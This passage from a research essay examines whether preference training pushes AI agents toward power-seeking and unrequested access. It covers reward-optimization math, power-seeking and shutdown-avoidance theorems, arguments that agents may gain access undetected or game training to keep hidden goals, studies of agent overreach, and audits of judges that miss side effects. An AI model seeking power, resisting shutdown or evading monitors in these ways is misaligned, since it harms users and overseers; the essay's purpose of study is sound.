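subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so the derivative has to be the same for every output:

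r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β = constant

Rearranging gives log(π(y) / π₀(y)) = r(y)/β + another constant, and therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this solution to train a model on comparisons directly, without fitting a separate reward model. Their method has the same optimum, so removing the reward model does not remove the effect.

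Z cancels when we compare two outputs. If an expansive response scores b more than a modest one, training multiplies the odds of the expansive response by exp(b/β).

If b = 0.5, raters choose the expansive response 62 percent of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula when all else is equal, which is a mild preference. If the agent initially expands in 20 percent of its responses, its odds of expanding are 0.25. With β = 0.25, training multiplies these odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises them to 1.85 and the frequency to 65 percent. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148, and the frequency rises to 97 percent.

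| β | Multiplier of the odds | Frequency, starting from 20% | Frequency, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% | 60% |

An agent that started at even odds and was trained with β = 1 would expand in 62 percent of its responses, exactly as often as raters prefer the expansive response. With a smaller β, the agent expands much more often than raters prefer, and the 38 percent of judgments that went the other way are barely reflected in its behavior. Even a preference that is hard to detect can matter. If raters choose the expansive response 52 times in 100, b is only 0.08, but training with β = 0.1 still raises the frequency of expansive responses from 20 to 36 percent.

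The formula magnifies disapproval just as strongly. With b = −0.5 and β = 0.1, expansion falls from 20 percent of responses to less than 0.2 percent. A slight preference among raters for or against unneeded access could therefore determine whether training makes it routine or nearly eliminates it.

These figures assume that the reward model has learned the bonus correctly and applies it to every expansive response, and that the two kinds of response are otherwise equally good. They also assume that training reaches the optimum, whereas real runs stop early and use networks that can only approximate it. The starting model must also produce some expansive responses for training to multiply. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 may therefore be a much stronger restraint in one laboratory's training run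 than in another's.

Best-of-N selection does not use β. If responses differ only in the bonus, the system picks an expansive one whenever at least one of the N responses is expansive. If 20 percent of responses are expansive, that happens 59 percent of the time for N = 4 and 97 percent for N = 16, even if the bonus is tiny. Differences in quality weaken the effect, because a good modest response can then beat a poor expansive one.

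### When raters like most expansion and hate some of it

A constant bonus is unrealistic, since raters will like some expansions and be appalled by others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. The paper studies agreement with a user's false beliefs, but its theorem covers any measurable trait of a response. Training makes a trait more frequent exactly when the trait is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's outputs. When optimization is weak, this means the trait becomes more frequent if responses with it score higher on average. Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring responses matter most and can reverse the direction of the change.

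For example, suppose the expansive responses to a prompt are of ten equally common kinds. Raters prefer nine of them to the modest response 60 percent of the time. The tenth deletes something important, and raters prefer it 1 percent of the time. Overall, raters choose expansive responses in 54 percent of comparisons, but the average score of these responses is slightly lower than the modest response's, because the tenth kind scores 4.6 below it and the others only 0.4 above it. With β = 0.1, training raises the share of expansive responses from 20 to 93 percent, although their lower average score would suggest a decrease. Training almost eliminates the tenth kind and multiplies the odds of each of the others, relative to the modest response, by 58.

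This may fairly describe what developers want, since the disasters disappear. But raters do not teach an agent restraint by punishing only visible disasters.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's starting frequency, so training has the largest effect on a model that starts out showing the trait about half the time. Their proofs about rater bias assume unlimited comparison data and exact optimization, though the results of their sycophancy experiments were in the predicted direction. In the constant-bonus case, their smallest correction that prevents amplification subtracts b from the score of every expansive response, which requires detecting expansion reliably.

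### Direct and indirect routes to power-seeking

So far, the evaluator has given credit for expansion itself, which is the direct route to power-seeking. Raters like the standing access in Response B, the reward model learns to score it highly, and training makes such access more common. If raters stopped liking it, this pressure toward power-seeking would end.

On the indirect route, no evaluator needs to approve of expansion or even know about it. For example, a program might give a score of 1 when the sales report passes its tests and 0 otherwise, without checking permissions. If extra access raises the agent's chance of passing from 80 to 90 percent, it raises the average score by 0.1. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of taking the extra access by e, so an agent that took it 20 percent of the time before training takes it 40 percent of the time afterward.

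The two routes should lead to different behavior. An agent shaped by the direct route should expand its power where evaluators can see it and in ways that impress them. An agent shaped by the indirect route should take whatever helps, including access that nobody will notice, and ignore permissions that are impressive but useless.

The indirect route also has a more ambitious version, in which the agent has learned a goal, plans how to achieve it, and recognizes that resources would help. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) relies on this version. It argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so systems that plan towards problematic objectives will by default have an incentive to seek it. This argument doesn't depend on AI systems resembling people, who also seek power. Carlsmith also considers the strong reply that developers can actively train against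 power-seeking and may not find this very hard, whereas evolution often selected for it in humans and never tried to prevent it.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the claim about usefulness in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice. An agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and its actions determine the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, only the next reward matters, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards matter almost as much as near ones. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest total reward after discounting.

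"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best result an agent could get from there. A rescaling keeps the figure finite and leaves out the reward the agent gets for already being in that state. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. From a dead end, the agent can only collect that one state's reward, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between staying put and moving permanently to one other state, it takes the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

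The theorems then count reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with Pac-Man. Going left leads to a ghost and immediate death, while going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. An agent that picks the most valuable outcome survives under four of the six, because two of the three outcomes leave it alive and each outcome gets the 10 in two assignments.

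Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, suppose the futures that one action leaves open include a relabeled copy of those that another leaves open. Then at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favor the first action as favor the second. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, and most shuffled reward functions favor avoiding it when the agent maximizes its long-run average reward.

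The definition of power here is broader than control over people. The same theorems suggest that optimal agents tend not to smash a vase as soon as they enter a room, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their result holds for any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that rearranging its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. An agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random is retargetable and survives two times in three, but an agent that always chooses death is not retargetable. The random agent has no preference for staying alive, so a "tendency" in these theorems need not involve any inclination towards power.

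### From optimal agents to trained ones

Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and an agent need not adopt its training reward as a goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for both facts by considering every goal that would have produced the behavior seen in training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that wanted the coin and one that wanted to reach the end would have behaved identically until someone moved the coin.

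The agent then arrives in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. For any compatible goal under which it prefers to shut down, another goal can be made by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep revisiting. The new goal fits the training record just as well because the situation is unlike anything in training. Under this goal, the agent prefers to carry on because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. If n states can be used for the swap, each goal under which the agent prefers shutdown has n counterparts under which it prefers to carry on, and n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. That is half for n = 1 and 99 percent for n = 99.

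Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from the goals compatible with its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that later rewards count heavily, and that the agent cannot reach any state from training once it is in the new situation.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for a language model. Its training starts from human writing, which probably makes some goals far more likely than others, and the drift penalty keeps it near that starting point. A language model also may not have a single goal that assigns a reward to each state of the world. The theorem concerns shutdown, and preferring to keep running is very different from gathering warehouse permissions. At most, the theorems show that power-seeking would be unsurprising in an idealized agent whose goals we knew very little about.

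*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes the use of state counts to predict what an agent will do. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. Either that prediction is reliable, and developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is also a poor guide to what an agent will do about shutdown, because an agent acts on the values it has and not on the shuffled versions of them that the theorems count.

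The objection weakens the theorems as forecasts. It does not affect the direct route, because that route depends on what raters reward rather than on a count of possible goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but shows that we often cannot rank an agent's options, such as money and information, by power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which an agent repairing a sales report does not have.

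### Does approval training create an incentive for power?

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that training could reinforce power-seeking indirectly. They imagine a future system, much more capable than those of their day, that developers train with human feedback on a wide range of computer tasks. They expect such a system to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing attempts to acquire them until acquiring resources becomes a goal in its own right, even if evaluators score every task correctly.

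Penalties might not solve the problem, because evaluators would penalize only the acquisitions they notice. Those they miss would still help with the task and earn reward. Ngo and colleagues therefore warn that negative feedback could teach agents to seek power more subtly. They offer all this as informal conjecture about systems that did not yet exist.

A more pessimistic argument extends the point about penalties to nearly all reward functions in use, because they depend only on an agent's outward behavior and its results. A penalty for taking forbidden access is in practice a penalty for getting caught, so "avoid forbidden access unless nobody will find out" earns at least as much reward as "avoid forbidden access." Outside money and computing power would help with almost any objective, so a capable planner that had learned the first rule would seek them whenever it could take them undetected.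 The argument's weak point is its assumption that an agent learns whatever earns the most reward. Training does not always find the highest-scoring strategy, and an agent that evaluators often catch might come to avoid the act altogether.

The opposing view starts from how raters compare single answers. Suppose a model writes two business plans, and a rater picks the better one by imagining how each would turn out, before anyone carries them out. A plan that only sounds profitable can win, so training can teach flattery and persuasive but wrong answers. A plan that would quietly bring resources to the model gets no higher score for doing so, because the rater scores it before any resources arrive. Elaborate schemes would also have to develop through many small improvements, and raters would mark down any bid for control they recognized.

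This is a good argument against the indirect route in that setting, but it is much weaker against the direct route because it assumes that raters dislike the expansion they recognize. The rater of Response B can see the standing access and may take it for diligence, in which case the agent doesn't need to disguise the access or plan far ahead. Approval training may also fail to remove power-seeking that an agent acquired in other training.

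### The length of the rewarded episode

Much of the disagreement depends on how long an agent's actions can keep affecting its score. An episode is the stretch of activity that a reward covers. Suppose that obtaining extra access lowers an agent's score by 0.3, because it takes time or annoys the evaluator, and adds 0.1 to the score of each later task in the same episode. With one later task, obtaining the access lowers the total score by 0.2. With three, the total is unchanged, and with ten, it rises by 0.7. If β = 0.25 and the agent starts by taking the access 20 percent of the time, training lowers that rate to 10 percent in the episode with one later task and raises it to 80 percent in the episode with ten, even though the evaluator dislikes the access equally in both.

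The theorems contain a similar result. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go left or right, with more options on the right. If only the next reward counts and every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, both directions are equally likely to be best, so the agent no longer tends to keep its options open.

The view that approval teaches only flattery is most convincing for the shortest episodes, in which a model gives a single rated answer. Agents that make hundreds of tool calls before a final grade have more time to benefit from access they gain early. If developers reset the environment after each task, that access still cannot help with the next one. Training would remove this limit if permissions or stored notes carried over between tasks and later scores counted towards earlier actions.

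Short episodes guard against the indirect route only if the agent's goals are equally short-sighted. Ngo and colleagues doubt they will be. They point out that InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French, and they expect goals to extend to longer periods in a similar way. But extending a goal by years is a much larger leap than extending it by a few steps.

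If long-range goals did arise, training might preserve them. Ngo and colleagues compare two agents whose goals differ from what the reward favors. An agent that plans only for the present acts on its own goal and scores badly, so training changes the agent. An agent that plans far ahead does what earns reward for now, so training leaves its goal in place and the agent can act on it later. Unlike the direct route, this requires an agent that understands its own training.

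Shortening the episode does not close the direct route. A rater who thinks that standing access will save time next month can reward the agent for taking it today, and the agent receives the whole bonus with its current answer. Because the rating already includes the expected future benefit, even an agent with no concern for the future would learn to take the access.

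## How people rate AI systems that take initiative

The formal models' predictions depend on whether raters like or dislike unneeded access, which nobody seems to have measured. No published study appears to have asked people to compare AI responses that differ only in scope expansion, so the evidence on human raters is indirect. It comes from people who permitted or refused an agent's actions, rated whole conversations, tried proactive assistants, or compared written answers.

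*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, came close to testing how people rate initiative. People compared two successful runs of the same task, so the outcome was equal. But they judged only which run was more efficient, meaning free of repeated tool calls and needless back-and-forth. Raters had no way to record an objection to an agent's extra permissions.

### What people permit when an agent asks

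*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In it, 113 U.S. residents with no professional software background supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's goals, and the other seven were unrequested and went beyond those goals. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action after reading a plain description of it. They allowed 94 percent of the necessary actions and 40 percent of the unrequested ones.

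| Unrequested action | Share of the 34 people who allowed it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

Without the phone call, the approval rate for unrequested actions drops to 32 percent. Reading bank transactions and reading private messages come closest to instrumental expansion, because they gave the assistant information it could use elsewhere. About two-thirds of people refused each, though looking at a bank account once gives an assistant much less than standing access would.

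These refusals are evidence against the second link, but the study shows only what people would authorize beforehand, and any action they allow is within the authorized scope. They might rate an agent quite differently if it had acted without asking. A rater would also see how the action turned out, and a harmless outcome may make it look like good service. People in the study considered each action separately, whereas a rater reading a long log might never notice that the agent had opened the bank account.

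Approval also depended on the procedure. Another group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes most times the assistant asked, so 60 percent of the unrequested actions went ahead. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable. Still, the gap suggests that people's tolerance for unrequested actions is not fixed.

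### Approval when users hand over decisions

The largest collection of real ratings comes from users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could disempower the user in three ways, by distorting the user's beliefs about reality, making moral judgments on the user's behalf, or taking over personal decisions and actions. In a common example of the third, the assistant wrote out complete romantic messages and told the user when to send them.

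Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. This held for all three kinds and across subject areas.

The pattern changed when conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below the baseline when the signs concerned users' actions or value judgments, though it remained above the baseline when users had apparently adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the regret that users often expressed in these conversations. Some users, for example, had sent messages that the assistant drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The method partly produces this reversal, because the classifier relied on such remarks to identify the conversations, and users who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. Still, the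 result fits the idea that people approve of this kind of help until they learn how it turned out.

Most of these users asked for direction, with questions such as "what should I say", so writing the message was within the scope they had authorized, though it may have been unwise. In the sales-report example, nobody asked the agent to give itself standing access. The Claude ratings show that people often approve when an AI system gains influence over them at their own invitation, but they don't show whether people approve of influence it gains uninvited.

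The ratings also covered whole conversations, so a user might have liked the assistant's warmth or speed and tolerated its verdict on a partner. The conversations were not compared with versions in which the assistant left the decision to the user, so we cannot tell whether those versions would have scored lower. People who seek this kind of guidance may also be generous raters in general. In the same paper, a test of a reward model found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering responses.

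### Proactive assistants

Studies of proactive assistants examine initiative more directly, because the assistant acts without a request. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 people programmed with three versions of one assistant. The prompt-only version waited for instructions. The proactive version started conversations and edited code by itself, deciding when to act based on what the programmer was doing. The third version was equally proactive, but it also used its own cursor to show where it was working in the editor and attached discussions to particular parts of the code.

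People needed less time to make sense of the proactive assistant's responses than of the prompt-only one's. But the proactive assistant disrupted their work and left them less aware of what it was doing. The version with a cursor was less disruptive, and people described it as more like a partner than a tool. They were still divided about control. Many liked concentrating on high-level design, while some felt they were losing their understanding of the code and worried about maintaining it.

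The study introduced the cursor and the attached discussions together, so it cannot separate their effects or show that people prefer initiative they can see. Seeing an assistant at work also has practical value, because a programmer who notices it editing the wrong function can stop it. People can therefore have a good reason to like visible initiative that has little to do with being impressed.

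In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether an assistant had overstepped, by having them rate its intrusiveness and respect for the user's autonomy. Before collecting these ratings, they had 34 people each compare ten pairs of storyboards showing an assistant in everyday situations. In 62 percent of the comparisons, participants preferred the assistant that had learned from simulated users' preferences to a generic one. They said they disliked even useful suggestions that came too early or too late, and liked an assistant that asked before acting. The two assistants' responses could differ in timing, wording and autonomy at once, so the 62 percent does not measure a dislike of initiative.

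The same people then went through ten interactions with an assistant and rated each for timing, intrusiveness, useful content, relevance and respect for autonomy. Those whose assistant adapted to their feedback reported more trust, comfort and satisfaction than those whose assistant did not, but the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. The overall quality score was the unweighted average of the five ratings, so an assistant with perfect marks on four and the worst possible mark for respecting autonomy would still score 0.8 out of 1. If developers trained on an average like this, a modest gain in usefulness could outweigh a clear complaint about overstepping.

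Risk seems to affect how much initiative people will accept. In an online experiment, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), people trusted an agent more and worried less about privacy when its autonomy depended on the risk than when it had no autonomy. Full autonomy made no significant difference. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working with a coding agent, describes changes that went beyond the prompt. Some were productive, and a developer would have been right to rate those highly.

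### Length, citations and other signs of effort

When extra work is hard to check, people may reward the appearance of it. Researchers can test this with written answers, because length and citations are easy to count. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' choices between answers from language models that could search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

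People may also be unaware of what sways them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities people said they valued with their ratings of responses. Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey of priorities had not asked about it. The association was modest in absolute terms. When length and four other features missing from the survey were added, the statistical model explained 23.1 percent of the variation, up from 19.5 percent.

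Experts are harder to impress. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to questions about scientific literature and preferred citations that supported the claim. Length also influenced them less, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources, and adjusted for which models wrote the answers and how much unique content each answer contained. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while an answer whose sources were one standard deviation more diverse was 1.8 points more likely to win. Length had no significant effect, so its effect in the earlier analysis may partly have reflected content or better models. However,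 length had a large effect in a separate set of only 169 comparisons.

This supports a limited form of the first link, in which people credit apparent effort when they cannot easily judge it. A busy employee who hears about "continuous monitoring with dedicated warehouse access" might give credit for it without checking, as a casual searcher does with a citation they haven't opened. A database administrator would probably see a permission that nobody requested. Unlike an unneeded citation, which does its reader almost no harm, unneeded access creates a risk, and people may stop giving credit once they see it.

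### Raters and the people who live with the result

A hired rater who prefers Response B moves on to the next comparison, while the employee who requested the repair still has an agent with standing access to the company's data a month later.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found that tasks can score highly for success even when the agent's actions surprise or worry some users. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, handle files and send messages, for five everyday tasks, and rated each task on several five-point scales. While planning a schedule, the agent wrote an extra file to the student's directory without saying so, which eight of the 20 said surprised them. The task still averaged 4.30 for success. Several students were concerned that the agent had read unrelated financial documents while looking for a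 tuition deadline, yet that task averaged 4.80. Training on the success scores alone would have ignored most of this unease, which Pochampally and colleagues call "delegation regret".

The regret was strongest when the agent emailed a professor without first showing a draft. All 20 students called the missing confirmation the riskiest part of the task. Their ratings of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. The agent did not expand its scope, because sending the email was part of the assignment, but the responses show that people may want a final check even on actions they have requested. The students used a test account and invented documents, so they did not face real consequences.

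In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found that people who had experienced a kind of agent failure judged it less harshly than those who only thought it plausible. They showed 73 experienced users short scenarios covering 23 kinds of failure, including work outside the task and bypassing security controls, and each person rated five kinds. On five-point scales, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less severe and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again.

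People may learn from experience that they can usually repair the damage. The users whom agents harmed most may also have stopped using them, and so been missing from a sample of frequent users. Even those who stay may understate the harm. One participant rated an agent's overstepping as only "slightly serious" after discarding all its changes and redoing the fix by hand. In another study, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users recognized that a coding agent left them with a weaker understanding than a chatbot did, but they still preferred the agent. The people an agent harms will therefore not always rate it more strictly.

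The survey by Mittal and colleagues also contains evidence against the second link. Participants gave bypassing security controls the highest average severity, 4.24 out of 5, and gave needless requests for permission only 1.93. The researchers also collected Reddit posts, which included 498 reports of agents working outside the task and 81 of agents asking too often, though this may only reflect that agents overstep more often. The survey presented every scenario as a failure, which invites disapproval, while a rater reading Response B gets no such hint. Participants also tended to expect the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice, so a rater who disapproves of hidden access could fail to mark it down because they don't notice it.

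### The missing experiment

None of these studies keeps the useful work the same and changes only what the agent gains. An experiment based on the sales report could do this. In every version, the agent repairs the nightly query and also rewrites the second job. The repair is either sound or has a small flaw that makes the report count refunded orders as sales. The agent's final message either mentions only the repair or also lists everything else the agent did, while the log always records everything. The agent either keeps to the temporary access it started with or also gives itself standing access to the data warehouse. Combining these three factors gives eight versions.

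The agent never uses the standing access during the task, so the access cannot improve the result. All the final messages are the same length, because raters might otherwise reward the longer ones. The messages describe the access neutrally, as "permanent access to the warehouse".

Researchers would randomly assign people to be raters or owners. Raters read the request, the final message and the log, score the run, and then choose between pairs of runs. Owners manage a small simulated company for several weeks. They make the request themselves, receive one version of the result, and earn more if their figures are accurate and they spend less time on problems. The researchers decide in advance what the standing access will lead to. Sometimes it speeds up a later repair, and sometimes the owner has to explain it in a security review, but on balance the owner loses some time. Owners score the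 run on the day they receive it and again at the end. Random assignment avoids comparing people who chose to keep using agents with people who did not. Having owners score twice separates the effect of owning the task from the effect of learning how it turned out.

| Pair of runs, otherwise identical | What a preference for the first run would show |
|---|---|
| Rewrite reported, against rewrite only in the log | Credit for making initiative visible |
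| Standing access reported, against no standing access | Credit for instrumental expansion |
| Standing access only in the log, against no standing access | Credit for expansion that raters had to discover |
| Sound repair, against flawed repair | Credit for task quality, as a yardstick |

The comparison between reported access and no access tests the second link. Suppose raters choose the run with access in 58 percent of these pairs, with a margin of error of 3 points. The link would then hold for these raters and this task. The bonus would be about 0.32, and training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of taking the access by about 25. If raters chose the run with access in 42 percent of pairs, the link would fail.

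A result near 50 percent needs more care because even a 52 percent preference can noticeably change an agent's behavior. Researchers would need about 4,900 independent comparisons to have the usual 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 52 percent preference from 50 percent, and about 780 for a 55 percent preference. A study of a few hundred comparisons that found "no significant difference" would therefore not refute the link. To refute it, the entire confidence interval would have to lie below a limit set in advance, such as 52 percent.

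Raters who overlook the agent's extra access will also choose the version with it about half the time. The researchers should therefore ask each rater afterwards which permissions the agent ended up with. If raters who answer correctly are indifferent to the extra access or dislike it, they are not rewarding it. If most raters answer wrongly, their scores will neither encourage nor discourage the extra access, so power-seeking could still be reinforced indirectly.

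Varying the quality of the repair shows whether raters will accept worse work from an agent that also gains standing access. If they often prefer a flawed repair with that access to a sound repair without it, training on their ratings could make the agent worse at the task while teaching it to gather permissions. If they favor the access only when the repair is flawed, they may be treating extra activity as a sign of diligence when they doubt the result.

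The owners' scores show whether the access still earns credit once its consequences are clear. If raters reward the access but owners mark it down by the end, delayed feedback from owners could correct the mistake. If owners also reward it after losing time to it, collecting feedback later would not help. Owners might even be more lenient than raters, as people with direct experience were in the survey by Mittal and colleagues.

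Raters may be most likely to credit the reported rewrite but penalize the standing access. Yan's participants behaved roughly this way when nearly all allowed the helpful phone call but most refused to let the assistant read bank transactions. The first link would then hold but the second would fail, at least for access that raters recognize as access. The researchers could test how much the ratings depend on that recognition by adding versions in which the message describes the same permission as "continuous reliability coverage." They would also need many tasks besides the sales report, since approval in Yan's study ranged from 21 to 88 percent across just seven actions.

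## What reward models and automated judges prefer

Running this kind of controlled comparison on an automated evaluator costs much less than running it on people. The results are also more relevant to training, because reward models and automated judges often supply the scores that agents learn from.

An audit holds the task fixed, varies one trait of the output, and checks which version scores higher. To test whether a reward model scores responses higher for standing access, a researcher could compare its scores for Response A and a copy that adds only the access. A judge that picks between two outputs has to see each pair twice, with the order reversed, because order can affect its choice. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reversed the order for four Claude and GPT judges on one benchmark, and between 1 and 29 percent of their verdicts changed.

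The auditor also needs to know which output the judge should prefer. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) establishes this without human labels by damaging a copy of a good output. If the judge prefers the damaged copy, it has made a mistake, and the type of damage suggests why. Audits of values have no right answer in this sense, so they can show only which values an evaluator tends to favor.

### Unnecessary tool calls

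Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, assembled 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories, with the same task and tools within each pair. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the tools' replies. Most came from ordinary runs by several models, and the researchers altered the rest to introduce a fault. A panel of AI judges decided which trajectory in each pair was better. Two people who independently judged 291 of the pairs largely agreed with each other.

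The pairs cover four kinds of scenario. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent.

| Scenario | Typical faults in the worse trajectory | Pairs | Accuracy of six reward models | Accuracy of twelve automated judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No available tool helps | Unnecessary or invented tool calls, needless refusal | 275 | 55–67% | 50–76% |
| Planning, easier tasks | Fabricated results, redundant calls, outdated plans | 253 | 56–80% | 55–85% |
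| Planning, harder tasks | The same | 231 | 45–74% | 36–75% |
| A tool fails | Repeating the failed call, giving up early | 361 | 49–75% | 52–75% |
| The agent should refuse | Complying, or refusing too late | 51 | 49–59% | 41–85% |

In the first scenario, a good agent answers directly or admits that it lacks the right tool. Wang and colleagues found that judges often marked down direct answers and preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls. They call this "effort bias" and attribute it to a learned rule of thumb that more tool use means more help. An agent trained on such scores could learn to score higher by making irrelevant calls.

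This is the most direct evidence that automated evaluators credit visible initiative, but Wang and colleagues describe the pattern without counting how often it occurred. The rate can't be calculated from the accuracy figures either. The median evaluator was right about 61 percent of the time in this scenario, but its errors include every kind of fault, and the most common fault in the worse trajectories was an invented tool call. A judge that accepts an invented call may be crediting the apparent effort, or may have failed to check the record.

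An unnecessary tool call is a mild form of initiative. A user who gives an agent a search tool has presumably authorized searches, and a pointless search wastes time without gaining the agent anything lasting. Effort bias is therefore evidence that evaluators favor visible initiative, but it is little evidence that their approval reinforces power-seeking.

The same benchmark shows two similar patterns. When a tool failed, judges tended to reward an agent for trying again, even if it repeated the exact call that had just failed. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that had completed the original plan. The second pattern is closer to rewarding scope expansion, because the user no longer wanted that plan and may have withdrawn permission for it. The paper doesn't give rates for these patterns either.

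The judges can still be useful despite these biases. Wang and colleagues had the strongest judge choose the best of four attempts by an agent on a separate test of tool use, and the agent's score rose from 48.7 to 55.1 percent. Training an agent on such a judge's scores would probably make it more capable while also reinforcing whatever behavior the judge wrongly rewards.

### Longer answers and longer runs

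An evaluator that credits effort might also prefer longer trajectories. KC calls this trajectory-length bias and proposes testing for it by adding redundant steps to a good trajectory and checking whether the evaluator prefers the padded copy. The paper reports results only for written text, where a small judge preferred a padded answer to the original in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones.

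Wang and colleagues' benchmark can't fill this gap, because the better and worse trajectories are about equally long in most scenarios. The exception is the scenario in which the agent should refuse, where the worse trajectories averaged 2,233 tokens (word fragments) and the better ones 1,219. The reward models did little better than guessing in that scenario. A preference for length would produce that result, but so would a preference for agents that do what the user asks, and 51 pairs are too few to tell which is responsible.

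Subramanian took more extensive measurements on written answers, testing 14 "decision models", which answer set questions with probabilities rather than text. Their accuracy was 13 to 33 percentage points lower when the more elaborate answer was the worse one than when it was the better one. The instructions had told every model not to reward length or formatting alone.

Length alone had much less effect. When Subramanian used lengthened versions of the worse answers, the four Claude and GPT judges changed only 3 to 6 percent of their verdicts. The problem also almost disappeared when a decision model had a correct reference answer. One such model, Jev 1.14, was then right about 90 percent of the time whichever answer was more elaborate. Evaluators seem to treat elaboration as a sign of correctness when they can't check correctness, much as casual searchers gave credit for citations they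 hadn't opened.

It is hard to predict from this how judges would treat longer agent runs. Extra steps may make an agent look diligent, but a judge reading the log can also see when the agent is repeating itself.

### What judges miss in a log

Subramanian tested this with 292 runs by agents working on websites. Experts had labeled each run for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition. The judges saw no screenshots. They read the goal, the web address and action at each step, up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, and a text version of the final page.

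The four Claude and GPT judges were good at detecting loops, with F1 scores of 84 to 90 percent, and poor at detecting side effects, with scores of 27 to 34 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of a judge's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Only 19 of the runs had side effects. A judge that flagged 18 runs, 6 of them correctly, would have a precision of 33 percent, a recall of 32 percent and an F1 of 32 percent. But a judge that found 17 of the 19 and raised 77 false alarms would have a similar F1, 30 percent. The scores show that the judges were unreliable about side effects, but not whether they mostly missed real ones or reported false ones. With so few cases, one more correct detection would move the score by several points.

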